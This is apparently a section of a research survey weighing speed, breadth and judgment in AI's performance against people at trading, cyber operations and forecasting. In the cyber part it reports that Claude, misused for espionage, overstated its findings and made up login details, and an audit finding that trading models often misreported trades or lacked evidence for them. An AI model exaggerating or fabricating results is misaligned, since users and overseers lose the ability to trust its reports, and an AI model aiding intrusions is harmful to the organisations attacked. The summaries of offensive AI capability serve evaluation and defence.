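Because the rivals are other machines, a firm can earn only a limited amount from extra speed. If every firm became twice as fast, their ranking would stay the same. The total at stake depends mainly on how often prices jump and how many shares are available at the old price. A new firm with better technology might take much of the $5 billion from the current winners, but it could not earn ten times that amount by being even faster.

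Some trading firms don't compete to be the fastest. Only about half the firms in the Swedish data reacted at close to the fastest speed, and some took around half a second. Baron and colleagues suggest that slower firms may use their computers for other purposes, such as combining information from news and orders.

### People and programs in the same market

Speed does not help in every kind of trade. In an experiment at Wuhan University, 746 students traded in simple computer markets, some against other students and some against programs. For each unit traded, the buyer earned their private value minus the price, and the seller earned the price minus their private cost. In some markets, three human buyers and three human sellers traded alongside six programs. Each program had the same values or costs as one of the people, so the two could be compared directly.

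The programs used a simple 1997 rule that adjusts their target profit as other traders' offers succeed or fail. A fast version acted about every second and a slow version about every five seconds. The table shows how much more or less the programs earned per trading period than their human counterparts, in the experiment's currency.

| Role | Fast program | Slow program |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | +35.8 | −18.4 |
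| Seller | −29.2 | −7.8 |

Fast programs beat people at buying, but slowing the programs down made them do worse than people. At selling, the fast programs did worse than people, and the slow ones came closer to matching them (their deficit of 7.8 was not statistically significant). The fast sellers lowered their prices too quickly and sold for less than they could have got by waiting. They did even worse in markets with only one or two sellers, where a patient seller has the most power over the price.

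Slowing the programs also changed the information they used, because the slow version did not respond to rejected offers. A rule from 1997 is a poor guide to the judgment of modern AI, but the result does show that speed can make a bad rule more harmful.

*Evidencing the “Robot Phase Transition” in Human-agent Experimental* reports laboratory evidence that when programs act faster than people can, programs trade more with each other, and so do people. If partners had been random, half of the trades in Wuhan would have been between a person and a program. The actual share was 48% with slow programs but only about 35% with fast ones. Experimenters who slow a trading program may therefore also change whom it trades with.

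Speed is more clearly useful in arbitrage and in reacting to news. Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023) had programs trade on price differences between two linked laboratory markets and found that the programs' gains reduced people's earnings. In *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023) announced public information about an asset's value during trading, so programs could react before people did. Programs that posted offers and waited for someone to accept them increased the total gains from trading but kept the increase themselves.

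### Better forecasts or more of them?

Stock analysts have days or weeks to study a company, so a few milliseconds make no difference. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built an "AI analyst" that predicted stock returns from company disclosures, industry trends and economic indicators. It beat most human analysts. People did better when the forecast required knowledge of how a business or industry worked, for example when a company had many intangible assets or was in financial trouble. The machine did better when there was a large amount of public information.

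A model that combined analysts' forecasts with its own data outperformed 57.8% of the analysts' forecasts and beat the machine alone in most years, according to IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023). A typical analyst would do better than about half of the forecasts, so the combined model was only modestly ahead. The 57.8% figure doesn't measure how much more accurate the model's forecasts were.

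It is hard to say how much of the AI analyst's lead came from better judgment. Covering more companies would not by itself raise the share of human analysts' forecasts that it beat. But it could read far more about each company than a person has time for, and its advantage was clearest where there was most to read, so at least part of its lead seems to have come from execution bandwidth. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving human analysts several extra weeks with the same documents.

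Covering thousands of companies is a separate advantage, because many slightly favourable bets can add up to a dependable profit. Aquilina and colleagues cite a remark by Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive of the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, that the firm was right 50.75% of the time. Suppose a trader has that success rate, all bets are the same size, and each one is independent of the others:

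| Number of bets | Chance that more than half succeed |
|---|---|
| 15 | 52% |
| 3,000 | 79% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% |

A trader who is right slightly more than half the time would be hard to tell from someone tossing a coin if they followed only 15 companies. Over 100,000 bets, the same judgment would almost guarantee a profit before costs. The high-frequency firm Virtu seems to have had this kind of advantage. Its chief executive said about 51% to 52% of its trades were profitable, yet the firm reported only one losing day in 1,238. At a 51.5% success rate, about 11,000 independent trades of equal size a day would make losing days that rare.

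Breadth, like speed, interacts with judgment. A trader who is right exactly half the time gains nothing from making more bets, and one who is right 49% of the time becomes more likely to lose overall.

The bets must also be reasonably independent, and running many copies of one model does not ensure that. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) followed 3,505 accounts in which copies of one language model traded small cryptocurrencies with users' money for 21 days. On one day, 1,544 of the accounts bought the same token within an hour. If the purchase was a mistake, it was essentially the same mistake repeated in every one of those accounts. The median account lost about half its value, and every trade carried a 2.3% fee.

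### Keeping hindsight out

Anyone testing a trading system on past prices has to make sure it is not using information from the future. The risk is especially high with language models, because they may have read about the test period during training. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over various 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. It did much worse on periods after its training data ended.

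Tests of trading rules can also accidentally use news before it was published. Many tests match headlines to prices by date, so a headline published on Tuesday evening appears to be available before the market closed that afternoon. Wang tested a rule that bought a stock for a day after good earnings news and bet against it after bad news. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When it could use each headline only after publication and traded at the next opening, it lost 0.07% per trade.

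The rule predicted well which way prices would move on the news, but by the next morning they had already moved. In the 2026 data, Wang found no measurable further gain an hour after a headline appeared. Interpreting a headline correctly is therefore worth little to a trader who acts on it slowly, and part of what looks like good judgment in a test on past data can come from assuming an impossibly fast reaction.

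To test judgment more fairly, Wang gave six small to mid-size language models a slow trading task. Every five trading days, after the market closed, the models chose which of 56 large American companies' stocks to hold, up to ten at a time, and their orders went through at the next opening. The test covered a rising market in 2026, a falling one in 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. In some runs Wang hid the names and dates to make it harder for the models to draw on training data about what happened next.

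Wang measured *alpha*, the return left after accounting for movements in the whole market and in common types of stock, such as fast-growing companies. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The average was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Wang also replaced each stock a model had traded with a random one from the same sector on the same day. Against these replacements, the models' choices ranked at the 54th percentile on average, when no skill would give the 50th. Removing the headlines or replacing them with news about other companies did not make the models' choices measurably worse.

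A simple rule that followed price trends earned 19.0% in 2026, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 earned 12.1% and the best model averaged 8.1%. The models had also sold most of their stocks by the bottom of the 2020 crash and were slow to buy them back.

These models were not the strongest available in late 2026, and large American companies are among the hardest to gain an advantage in because so many people study them. No human traders took part, so Wang's results show that the models did not pick stocks well, but not whether experts would have done better under the same rules.

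A test in the Chinese stock market gave a similar result, with more extreme returns. Klement (2026), in *AI cannot pick stocks*, reports that the model Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85.3% between the start of 2024 and April 2026, while the index gained 36.9%. Another model, Kimi, lost 24.2%. But according to the underlying study, *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), most of the models' returns came from market movements and the types of stock they held. Picking individual stocks added close to nothing for one model and reduced returns for all the others.

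A trading system's high return can also come from parts that don't use AI. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines language models with fixed rules. Its simulated account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, compared with 14.4% for an S&P 500 fund, although it also had a larger fall along the way. During that period, the account ran on fixed backup rules instead of the language models' analysis.

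### Language models in live markets

A live contest solves the hindsight problem because the outcomes are still unknown when the models trade. The best-known one, Alpha Arena, gave six leading models $10,000 each of real money in October 2025 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, by the organiser Nof1, reports that the models could make a decision every two or three minutes and received price data but no news. Nof1 chose this pace to test whether a model could make good choices given a reasonable amount of time.

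After 16 days, Qwen3 Max had $12,231 and DeepSeek had $10,489, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The other four models lost between 31% and 63%, according to Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto*, though reports differ on their exact balances. Trading costs contributed to the losses, especially in early runs, where the models traded too often and fees wiped out small gains. In the contest, Gemini made 238 trades and Claude made 38.

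The models also took large risks. In one trade that Nof1 describes, Claude had about $10,300 in its account and borrowed money to open a bitcoin position worth about $67,000. A 1.5% fall in the price would have cost a tenth of the account. Instead, bitcoin rose nearly 3% in 16 hours, and the trade made about $1,800. Claude still finished the contest with a loss of at least 30%.

Later contests also had mixed results. Finviz's *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading* reports that Grok 4.20 was the only model to make a profit in a follow-up with American stocks, ending with about $11,060. In *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues ran ten models in live currency markets for six weeks. Qwen again did well, but DeepSeek, which had come second in Alpha Arena, was among the larger losers. GPT, which had come last, roughly broke even. The model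 versions and markets differed, so comparing the contests is not a clean test of whether the same models keep winning. In the currency contest, too, trading more often did not reliably bring higher returns.

A few weeks of trading cannot show much about skill. Wang's runs lasted about a year each, and the estimated alpha from a typical run had a standard error of 7.2 percentage points a year. If a model's choices added 3% a year, it would take about 23 years at that level of random variation to show that the gain was two standard errors above zero. In a 16-day contest, the same advantage would add about 0.13% to the account, while luck would typically change it by about 1.5%. Luck would matter much more with borrowed money and cryptocurrencies.

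A trader can also win by luck. The best of six equally unskilled traders would finish about 1.3 standard deviations above average. Wang found that even over a whole year, two runs of the same model in the same market ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average when only the random seed changed.

Grading individual decisions gives researchers more data than comparing final balances. Wang's models made 9,101 trades, and half of those trades beat the market over the next five days. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) instead checked whether 13 models trading Chinese stocks reported their trades accurately and had evidence for them. It found at least one problem at 73% of the points at which the models traded, most often with the evidence. An audit like this can catch weak judgment even when the trades make money.

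Barton and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between language models and ordinary people in live markets. From June to August 2026, they tracked AI agents that users had set up to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a matched group of human traders. Over a week, 15% of the agents and 53% of the people made a profit. Both groups typically held a position for about two hours, so reaction speed is unlikely to explain the difference.

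The agents would probably have done worse with real money, because most of their accounts were simulated and the simulation left out some trading costs. However, the comparison may also be unfair to the agents, because the human traders came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may favour successful ones, and users chose many of the agents' settings. One combination of settings accounted for about 11% of the agents' positions but 62% of the positions the exchange would have closed because their losses were too large. The agents also typically borrowed to trade at five times their stake, regardless of how unstable the price was. Users were responsible for some of these failures of judgment.

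Barton and colleagues also replayed 416 trading situations with several frontier models and found no statistically significant differences in the quality of their decisions. None of the models may have had much skill at this task, or the differences may have been too small to detect with 416 situations.

### When everyone has the same idea

A good trade stops being profitable once enough others make it, whereas a mathematical proof stays correct however many people learn it. Suppose a program works out that a share priced at $100 is worth $104. If only one firm has the program, it can buy the share for about $100. If twenty firms have it, their buying pushes the price towards $104, and most of the profit disappears even though the program's estimate is as accurate as before.

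Something similar seems to have happened among stock analysts. In an earlier version of their paper, Cao and colleagues found that the AI analyst's lead over human analysts shrank as the humans gained access to new kinds of data and to AI tools at their firms. This could happen without the AI's forecasts getting worse, because the human analysts had improved, partly by using the same methods.

When more firms race for a stale quote, each is less likely to win, but the winner still gets the whole profit. Baron and colleagues found that the fastest firms' share of revenue in the Swedish market did not decline over five years, even as new competitors entered and the leading firms all became faster. A firm can therefore keep profiting from being faster for as long as it stays ahead, while a better forecast is profitable only until others make the same forecast or the price reflects it.

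Profit is a poor measure of a machine's judgment. A program could understand companies far better than any human analyst and still earn no alpha if it trades at prices already set by other programs that understand them equally well. The failure of language models to beat the market shows that their judgment has not been good enough to find much that the rest of the market has missed, but it does not prove that their judgment is worse than a human expert's.

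### What speed, breadth and judgment can explain

Speed accounts for nearly all of machines' lead over people in latency arbitrage. Little headroom remains there, because machines already beat people in practically every race and further improvements mostly affect which firm makes the profit.

Breadth could explain much of the success of firms that make thousands of small bets a day. With that many bets, a success rate barely above 50% can be enough, but the extra percentage point or two could come from better forecasts, faster orders or lower costs. No study cited here separates these causes for a successful quantitative trading firm, and such firms have good reason to keep their methods secret.

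The best evidence that machines have better judgment comes from the machine analysts, whose lead over people was real but fairly small and may have come partly from reading more. Language models have not yet shown a reliable advantage in picking stocks slowly and without hindsight. A fairer comparison would give experts and the strongest current models the same companies, documents and deadlines, and grade thousands of their forecasts individually. Without such a test, we can't say what percentage of machines' overall lead in trading comes from judgment.

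## How much of AI's advantage in cyber operations is speed and scale?

An AI agent has outscored nine out of ten security professionals in a test on a real university network, and newer models can take over simulated company networks from start to finish. These agents work quickly, follow several leads at once and often cost less than people. Speed and scale probably explain much of their advantage, but no study cited here has measured how much. Measuring it would require a test on the same systems that offsets the agents' advantage in speed and scale.

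Cyber operations involve at least four kinds of work, and speed helps more with some than with others.

Finding security flaws means searching programs and networks for mistakes that an attacker could exploit. A big program can have millions of lines of code, so it helps to read quickly and to have many copies of an AI reading different parts. Judgment matters in deciding where to look and in telling a dangerous mistake from a harmless one.

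Exploitation means showing that an attacker could use a flaw. A working attack is good evidence of this, so an agent can keep trying until one succeeds. But some attacks need several small flaws combined in the right way, and an agent that does not understand the program is unlikely to find the combination by luck.

An attacker has to move through a network from one computer to the next, and most steps depend on earlier ones, so extra copies of the AI help less. Speed may let the attacker finish before anyone responds, but a careless mistake may set off an alarm and prevent another attempt.

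An AI may be able to write a patch for a software flaw in minutes, but someone still has to confirm the flaw, make sure the patch breaks nothing else and get people to install it.

### Agents and professionals on the same network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which ten professionals and AI agents looked for ways into a university network of about 8,000 computers. Each professional received $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours. The strongest agent was ARTEMIS, which the researchers built for the study. Its supervisor assigns tasks to other agents, and a separate step checks findings before reporting them. The researchers ran two versions of ARTEMIS for 16 hours and counted only the flaws found in the first ten. More serious and more technically difficult flaws scored higher.

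| Participant | Valid findings | False alarms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 0 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 | 2 | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 0 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 | 5 | 53.2 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 0 | 25.4 |

Running the better version for ten hours cost about $590, and running the GPT-5 version cost about $180. But seven of the 22 reports from the two versions were false alarms, compared with two of the professionals' 71.

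ARTEMIS clearly benefited from working on several things at once. When it found a possible lead, it could send an agent to investigate while it carried on with other work. It ran up to eight of these agents at once, and just under three on average. One professional, by contrast, noted a vulnerable server but never went back to it, though other participants reported it. Raw speed seems to have mattered less, since ARTEMIS typically went longer between reports than the professionals did.

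Lin and colleagues describe one flaw that both versions of the AI agent ARTEMIS exploited and all ten professionals missed. It was on an old server whose web page would not load in modern browsers. The professionals gave up, but ARTEMIS did not need a browser. Six of the ten had found the same weakness on a newer server, so they missed this one because of their tools rather than their understanding. In another case, eight of the professionals found a serious flaw that ARTEMIS missed because of its own tools. The flaw required using a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS does badly, and the agent reported only minor problems on the same page.

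To find out why ARTEMIS missed flaws that people had found, Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version five levels of hint for each of four flaws, with up to two hours per try. The agent found all four flaws at least once, but only 8 of the 20 tries succeeded. The researchers concluded that it could carry out the attacks but had trouble recognising where to look. This is a weakness in judgment, and extra copies would not fix it if they all overlooked the same things. But the results were noisy. For two of the flaws, the agent failed with one hint and then succeeded with a vaguer one.

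The study also suggests that scale and judgment interact. CyAgent, a simpler agent program that stopped after just under two hours, scored 19.4 with GPT-5 and 23.6 with Claude Sonnet 4. ARTEMIS scored 53.2 with GPT-5 and 95.2 with Claude Sonnet 4 agents under a mixture of supervising models. Changing the models added about 4 points in CyAgent and 42 in ARTEMIS, where they could work for longer and follow more leads. But each score comes from a single run, and ARTEMIS also helps its models plan and check their work, so the two programs differ in more than scale.

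Ten hours is short for this kind of job, which usually takes one to two weeks. Together the professionals found 49 different flaws, most of which were each found by only one or two people. Someone with two weeks would presumably have found many more. ARTEMIS might have too, so we can't tell from the study who would be ahead after two weeks. The university's staff also knew about the test and approved actions that they would normally have blocked.

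### Hacking competitions

In a capture-the-flag contest, teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden pieces of text called flags. A flag is either right or wrong, so a team knows at once whether it has succeeded.

Petrov and Volkov describe a contest between human and AI teams in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025). Of the 403 teams that registered, 152 human teams and six AI teams solved at least one of the 20 challenges. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19. The best AI team finished in the top 5% of all registered teams, or the top 13% of those that solved at least one challenge. The agents were only about as fast as the best human teams, whose members credited their speed to long experience with the standard methods.

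The agent CAI came first among the AI teams. According to *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), it solved one challenge four minutes before a human team and reached its last flag 30 minutes before the next AI team. Several AI teams had similar scores, so their order mostly reflected speed. Speed is little help, however, when an agent does not know how to solve the remaining challenges. In a second contest, with 62 challenges, Petrov and Volkov report that CAI solved 20 and finished 859th, while another agent, based on Claude Code, solved five and finished 2,496th.

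Human teams also overtook CAI in a contest on industrial control systems, much as people overtook the agents on RE-Bench. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025) reports that CAI reached 10,000 points 37% faster than the average for the top five human teams. By the thirteenth hour, though, it had 15,100 points to the leading team's 17,100. By the nineteenth, it was stuck on 17,100 while human teams were approaching 19,000. It left two challenges unsolved. Only the top three human teams solved one of them, and nobody solved the other. We should expect this pattern when an agent's early lead comes from speed.

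The choice of model also makes a large difference. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) tested three models in four agent programs and compared them with the top ten human teams in a contest. One advanced agent beat most of those teams in about a fifth of the running time. Averaged over the four programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 48.5% of the challenges and the older, smaller Haiku 3.5 solved 14.7%. Haiku is a fast model, so slowness is unlikely to explain its poor results.

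Comparisons of solving times can exaggerate AI's speed advantage. On one challenge in *AIRTBench* (2025), a test of attacks on AI systems, people took an average of 41.6 hours and models took between 0.4 and 1.4 minutes. But 82% of the people solved it, so it can't have been very hard. Three frontier models solved a harder challenge, each in 10% of its attempts. The human average on that challenge was 1,296.5 hours, or 54 days without a break. These human times almost certainly include time when people were asleep or doing something else.

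### Longer attacks and larger budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on longer operations, such as taking over The Last Ones, one of its simulated company networks. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first to finish all the steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Both could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so a larger token budget does not explain the difference.

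A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also finished a second network, which no model had done before, in three of ten. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, an attacker needs five independent attempts for an 83% chance of at least one success. At 60%, two attempts give an 84% chance. Better judgment can therefore reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs by several, although ten runs are too few to show that the newer version was twice as reliable.

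Those saved attempts could matter a great deal on a defended network, where a failed attack might alert someone. AISI's networks had no active defenders, and the tests did not penalize agents for actions that would normally raise an alarm. The results show that a model can carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network it already has access to, but not how well it would do against people trying to stop it.

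AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* also provides, in effect, a speed-strength curve for cyber tasks, with tokens in place of time. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even at the higher limit, an average attempt cost about $10.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the gain from using more tokens by how long the tasks take human experts. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% success rate on tasks that take an expert about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours, so 20 times as many tokens let them handle tasks about seven times as long. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set takes 12 hours. AISI also timed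 experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

Models have also improved a lot without larger budgets. In February 2026, AISI estimated that, with a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens, the length of task the best models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than that trend. This looks like improving judgment, although larger models use more compute per token, so equal token budgets do not guarantee equal compute. When o3 was one of OpenAI's leading models, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* found that the best models succeeded half the time on tasks lasting six minutes, but that study used different tasks and a lower success threshold.

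In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used 71 of AISI's cyber tasks to look more closely at what had improved. Newer models solved tasks that older ones could not and succeeded more consistently, with the largest gains on harder tasks. They also used fewer tokens. The newly solved tasks suggest that the improvement was not mostly about speed.

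It is less clear how much several agents working separately would add. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones on the same total budget, but only on tests outside security. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, the chance of at least one correct answer rose from 42% to 61% with the budget split ten ways. On TerminalBench, where agents do practical work through a computer's command line, it rose only from 66% to 72%. Breaking into a network is more like TerminalBench, because an agent has to build on what it has already done. If the results carry over, an agent that can keep working usefully for a long time would do nearly as well as ten that split the same budget and each start from scratch.

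### A largely automated spying campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a group that had used Claude to break into organisations and steal data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. At its busiest, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could have matched.

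Many of those requests may have achieved little, so the rate measures activity better than progress. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, including login details that did not work. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic then thought a fully autonomous attack was still unlikely.

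The attackers used AI mainly for speed and scale, and kept the most important decisions for themselves. That could mean Claude's judgment was too poor for those decisions, or only that the attackers did not trust it. About five months later, Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack without a human making any of its decisions, but nobody was defending that network.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

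Before releasing a model of the same class to the public, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in important software. This programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in usage credits.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence on whether Mythos Preview was as big an advance as Anthropic had suggested. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test exploitation, into a single scale. On that scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

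The benchmark results are good evidence of better judgment in exploitation. On several of the benchmarks, the model starts with a description of the flaw, so being able to search a lot of code doesn't help it. Most of the benchmarks also score single attempts rather than the best of many, although an agent can try many things within one attempt.

The gain in finding flaws is harder to measure. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search also rose sharply, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The security company AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But recognising a known flaw is easier than discovering it in a large program, so this is only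 weak evidence against the new model's advantage.

Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provides a better check because its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in it. VulnCheck, a company that tracks security flaws, notes that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. However, curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find.

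Organisations that used the model on their own software were more impressed. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla considered it as good as an elite security researcher, but said it had not found any new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including Mythos Preview, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in less than three weeks. Both accounts suggest that the models did work experts already knew how to do, but much faster.

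Anyone with access could settle the question by giving Mythos Preview and an older model the same programs and the same budget, then counting the flaws that maintainers confirm. When Epoch AI wrote its review, no benchmark for finding flaws in source code still separated the best models.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a method for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message came from the right sender. Its designers wanted it to withstand future quantum computers and had entered it in a US competition to choose new standards. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

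In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions were still impractical to attack, and no real products used HAWK. But restoring the lost security would have required doubling the key size, which would have removed much of HAWK's appeal. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK on July 29, according to The Hacker News (2026).

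The project took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who ran it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice about managing the project. Two of the agents looked into the key idea. One rejected it too early, while the other worked out how to use it, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. Running several agents may well have mattered, because a single agent that made the same mistake could have dropped the idea for good.

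Specialists had already done much of the work. Van Gent and Pulles (May 2025) proved in *HAWK* that an attacker who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry could halve the scheme's security. Mythos Preview found a way to obtain such a symmetry, which they had not done. The attack in Straznickas and Weis (2026) combines this discovery with van Gent and Pulles's method and an earlier one by Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers.

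In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent said that, in hindsight, only one modest step had been missing. Ducas said that three or four earlier attacks by other researchers had come very close, and that finding the right direction is harder than taking the last step. A person reached similar results later the same week. This suggests that the missing step was within human reach, though it is unclear whether that person already knew about Anthropic's attack, which would have made the search easier.

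The cryptographer Matthew Green argued on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that the attack used no fundamentally new mathematics and came from applying known tools more thoroughly. He also thinks too few people have studied such problems for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain. Reviewers had two years, but they also had other candidates to study and other work to do. Nobody appears to have counted the hours that experts spent looking for this particular weakness, and sixty hours of work by several agents may have been more than any specialist had given it.

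Still, van Gent and Pulles knew why such a symmetry would matter and had not found one that worked. Mythos Preview therefore seems to have matched or exceeded good specialists on an important step, with a lot of concentrated effort. This is much weaker evidence that its judgment is far better than that of the best humans. A fairer comparison would have given several cryptographers the 2025 paper and a few uninterrupted weeks.

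Scale played a more obvious part in a second result, on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Mythos Preview improved the best attack on a deliberately weakened version by a factor of 200 to 800, although the attack is still far from practical. The work used about a billion output tokens. One agent writing 100 tokens a second would have needed 116 days to produce them, but the project took roughly a week. People also supplied some of the judgment. The model's early responses firmly ruled out any improvement, and a researcher had to push it several times to keep looking for something original. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the result was correct.

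### More reports than repairs

Checking takes a long time in software security as well. Risky Bulletin reported an early count of 23,019 flaws that Mythos Preview had found through Project Glasswing, including 6,202 that were serious or suspected to be. People had confirmed just over 1,500 of the serious ones, and almost 100 had a patch.

Five months into the project, VulnCheck counted 202 fixed findings in Anthropic's public ledger, across 113 software projects. That is about 0.9% of the 23,019 flaws in the early count, although many of those were still unconfirmed. The share actually fixed may be higher, because repairs can take time to appear in the ledger.

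Some of the reports also repeated others' work. VulnCheck found more withdrawn and duplicate findings in the ledger than fixed ones. It also noted that in several cases a patch seems to have come out before Anthropic reported the flaw. AISLE, for example, had already found and fixed one in the encryption software OpenSSL. As more companies search the same popular programs with similar models, a growing share of their findings may be duplicates.

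AI can both find and repair software flaws. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. No human teams worked on the same programs, so the contest did not show whether the systems were better than people or only faster and cheaper. The organisers could also check repairs against the flaws they had planted, while maintainers outside the contest have to work out whether a reported flaw is real and whether the repair will cause problems elsewhere.

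A large company that controls its own software can patch it much faster than a handful of volunteers can patch theirs. Microsoft, for example, releases patches every month. But customers still have to install them, and AI has less influence over how quickly they do.

Attackers use only a small fraction of the flaws that people and programs find. According to a discussion of VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), far more flaws were recorded than before, but the number that attackers exploit was not growing from year to year. The exploited share must therefore have fallen.

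A defender who repaired flaws in random order would spend almost all their time on ones that no attacker uses. If attackers used 1% of 100,000 recorded flaws, for example, most of the benefit would come from repairing those 1,000, if someone could identify them in advance. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at judging how severe a flaw is and raised fewer false alarms. For defenders with many reports and few people to handle them, that may be more useful than finding flaws faster.

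## How far above experts could better judgment alone go in predicting world events?

Questions about elections, wars and policy usually stay open for weeks or months, so a forecaster gains nothing by answering a second sooner. This makes them a better test of judgment alone than trading or hacking. On these questions, the best AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. Whether they can do much better depends on how much of the experts' remaining error comes from poor judgment rather than unforeseeable events.

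### Scoring a forecast

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a party an 80% chance of winning an election. If the party wins, the score is (1 − 0.8)^2 = 0.04, and if it loses, the score is 0.8^2 = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

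Even the best possible forecaster cannot average a score of zero. Suppose that, given all the available information, the party has a 70% chance of winning. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the party wins and 0.49 if it loses, for an average of 0.21, all of it irreducible error. Someone who says 60% averages 0.22, because misjudging a probability adds only the square of the mistake (0.1^2 = 0.01). It takes a lot of questions to detect a difference that small.

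Nobody can check that 70% is the true probability, though. A better forecaster might notice something that divides such elections into two equal groups, one where the party has a 90% chance and one where it has 50%. The average score would then fall to 0.17, so part of the error that looked irreducible would have been due to missing that distinction.

### Level with the professionals

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a tournament called FutureEval, in which bots compete with ten Pro Forecasters chosen for their records on the site. Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots and does the same for the Pros. For each question, it divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the Pros gave it. The bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of that ratio, so a tie scores zero.

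| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | Pros' equivalent probability where bots gave 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 56% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 60% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 61% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 50.6% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 50.1% |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the Pros' lead was far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either side could still be somewhat better. Four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

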